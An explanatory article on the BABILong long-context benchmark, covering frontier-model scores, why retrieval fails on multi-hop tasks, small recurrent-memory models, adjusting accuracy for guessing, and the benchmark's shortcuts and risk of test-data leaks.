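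The 2026 scores may understate what the models can do with a complete text. The reported input averages about 130,000 tokens per question, but it should average nearly 400,000 if the questions were spread evenly over the five lengths. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts only 200,000 tokens, so the longest texts cannot have fitted. The models probably received shortened texts for some questions, which may have left out statements they needed. Claude also wrote fewer than about 90 tokens per answer, which left it little room to work through the steps.

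Opinions differ on whether the benchmark by Kuratov and colleagues is still hard. The Stanford catalogue of model answers marks it as saturated. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses Task 3 for its experiments because even frontier models had not saturated it. The scores of Claude and GPT support the view that the benchmark is still hard for models that read everything in one pass.

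### Why retrieval fails on Tasks 2 and 3

Retrieval is a common way to avoid long inputs. A program splits the text into pieces, turns each piece and the question into vectors, and gives the language model only the pieces whose vectors are most similar to the question's. On Task 1, GPT-4 with retrieval scored about 60% at any length. Splitting the text into single sentences worked better than splitting it into pieces of 512 tokens, and retrieving twenty sentences instead of five did not help. Kuratov and colleagues used only 50 questions per length, so the 60% score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

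Retrieval did far worse on Tasks 2 and 3, where accuracy fell below random guessing. Two properties of the method explain this:

- **It searches only once.** The question "Where is the milk?" resembles "Mary got the milk there" but not "Mary travelled to the hallway", so the program passes over the second statement. The two-hop memory network of 2015 solved this by searching again with Mary's name.
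- **It loses the order.** The program returns the most similar sentences without keeping track of which came first. If it finds three of Mary's moves, the language model cannot tell which was the last. This already hurts on Task 1, and Task 3 is about nothing but order.

Letting the model search repeatedly removes both problems. In their second condition, Belcak and colleagues stored the text as a file and gave the model ordinary command-line tools. It could look up a word, see the matching line numbers, read a short stretch around them and search again. To locate the milk, it could search for "milk", find Mary, then search for "Mary" and take the match with the highest line number. The model's input never exceeded 16,000 tokens. Claude's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 92.0% and GPT's from 70.7% to 94.0%. At list prices, the cost for all 550 questions fell from $360.50 to $57.20 for Claude and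 from $283.60 to $16.12 for GPT.

Claude also wrote far more per question when it searched, so part of its gain may come from the extra reasoning. GPT wrote about the same amount in both conditions, so extra reasoning cannot explain its gain. BABILong suits word searches unusually well because its stories use only a few names, objects and verbs. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about mostly natural documents, searching lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and raised GPT's by 1.8.

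Retrieval with a single search still seems to work poorly. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models on 200 BABILong questions and found that they answered less well from sentences retrieved by word matching than from the full text. The confidence intervals overlap, so this finding agrees with the 2024 result only in direction.

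### Small models trained on the tasks

In the 2024 paper, models with fewer than 140 million parameters handled the longest texts. The recurrent memory transformer (RMT) reads a text in segments of 512 tokens and carries 16 memory vectors from each segment to the next. Kuratov and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, with 10,000 examples and texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. RMT lost little accuracy up to 128,000 tokens and still scored well at 10 million. A variant called ARMT answered Task 1 questions about texts of 50 million tokens. Mamba, another small recurrent model, did better on Task 3 but was too slow to test beyond 128,000 tokens.

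The RMT's memory hardly changes while the model reads book text but changes visibly when it reads a bAbI statement, which shows that the model has learned to filter out the book text. Kuratov and colleagues concede that the small vocabulary they used makes this easier, because a trained model can quickly learn which words mark a statement. The result at 50 million tokens is therefore good evidence that a small memory can preserve a few facts across a very long text, but weak evidence that the model could pick out important facts in a text whose wording it does not know in advance.

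*ATLAS* (2025) reports that its model, trained on the benchmark, keeps its accuracy above 80% at 10 million tokens. *Titans* (2025), an earlier design that stores what it reads in its own parameters, loses accuracy at that length. *Mastering long context multi task reasoning with transformers and recurrent memory* trains a single RMT on Tasks 1 to 5 together and reports leading results up to 32,000 tokens. But *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* reports that RMT and Mamba, when trained on stories without added text, had trouble with long texts and with answers they had not seen in training.

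### What the accuracy measures

A model can get a BABILong question wrong because it failed to find the relevant statements, or because it found them and combined them wrongly. Comparing its scores with and without the book text shows which. If a model scores 40% on the plain Task 3 stories and 38% at 64,000 tokens, it has trouble with the task itself, and the added text hardly matters. If it scores 99% on the plain Task 1 stories and 60% at 64,000 tokens, it has trouble finding the statements in the longer text.

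Guessing has to be subtracted here too. With *a*₀ for the accuracy on plain stories, *a* for the accuracy with book text and *g* for the guessing rate, the share of the model's ability that survives the added text is

(a − g) / (a₀ − g).

*Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) shows why *g* belongs in the formula. Its 7-billion-parameter model, MegaBeam, accepts 512,000 tokens. MegaBeam's Task 3 score fell from about 35% on shorter texts to 18% at full length, which the paper describes as 51% retention. But always naming the most common room would score 21.5%, so no measurable ability remained. On Task 2 the model scored 3%, far below guessing, which suggests that most of its answers no longer named a plausible room. *CoRA-Bench* (2026) measured the guessing rate directly. Its reader model correctly answered 31.1% of 500 BABILong questions with the full text and 15.0% with no text.

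The official scoring method also affects the scores. According to *Voltic*, the official scorer looks for the correct answer in the part of the output before the first period, so a model that begins with a sentence of reasoning can be marked wrong even if it then answers correctly. *Randomized YaRN* describes the official metric as an exact match, so two papers that both cite the official method may not score answers the same way.

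The smaller test set has 100 questions per task and length. *Voltic* notes that some questions differ between lengths, so a dip between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens may come from harder questions. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 85%, chance alone can shift the score by about seven points either way. The larger set, with 1,000 questions per task up to 128,000 tokens, is better for comparing lengths.

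### Agreement with other benchmarks

Kuratov and colleagues compared BABILong with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and with RULER, another test that hides items in long texts. Without book text, BABILong ranks models much as MMLU does, but the agreement weakens as the texts get longer. RULER's correlation with MMLU is high at every length. At 64,000 tokens it is 0.910, compared with 0.455 for BABILong.

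The BABILong paper concludes that the benchmark is better at detecting how models differ on long texts, from lengths as short as 2,000 tokens. The correlations with MMLU are consistent with this conclusion. However, scores close to guessing also lower a correlation, and several of the 2024 models scored below 30% at 64,000 tokens. The comparison shows that BABILong measures something other than MMLU at that length, but it does not establish how much of the difference is skill with long texts.

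### Easily spotted statements and leaked answers

A bAbI statement such as "Sandra journeyed to the bathroom" stands out in a nineteenth-century essay. Kuratov and colleagues intended this, because a model can then recognize the statements after a few examples, and almost any text can serve as padding. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, object that a statement unrelated to the surrounding text gives models a shortcut. They report that models retrieve such statements more easily than ones that fit the text, and that this gap appears as the tasks get harder.

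LongBioBench hides one invented biography among many others. Across twelve models, its scores at 128,000 tokens had a correlation of 0.853 with scores on a set of real-world tasks, against 0.559 for RULER. The LongBioBench paper rates BABILong as fluent, extendable and safe from leaks, but neither coherent nor configurable. The "not configurable" rating is harsh, because BABILong's users can choose the task, the length and the source of the background text.

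The 2026 scores show that the shortcut has not made BABILong easy for models that read the whole text without having trained on the benchmark. The shortcut matters more for trained models, which can learn exactly what the statements look like. Two projects avoid the mismatch. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* pads stories with sentences in the style of bAbI, and *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) builds long versions of the bAbI stories in several languages to go beyond hidden statements.

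A generated benchmark such as BABILong is protected from leaks of test data into training data only if its stories are newly generated, although Kuratov and colleagues claim that such benchmarks are immune. According to their data sheet, the released test set combines the official bAbI test questions with books from the test portion of PG19. Both sources are public, and the finished BABILong texts have been public since 2024. Yang, Huang and colleagues note that a model may find an inserted sentence more easily if it has memorized the surrounding text, so a leak-proof test needs new background text as well as new stories.
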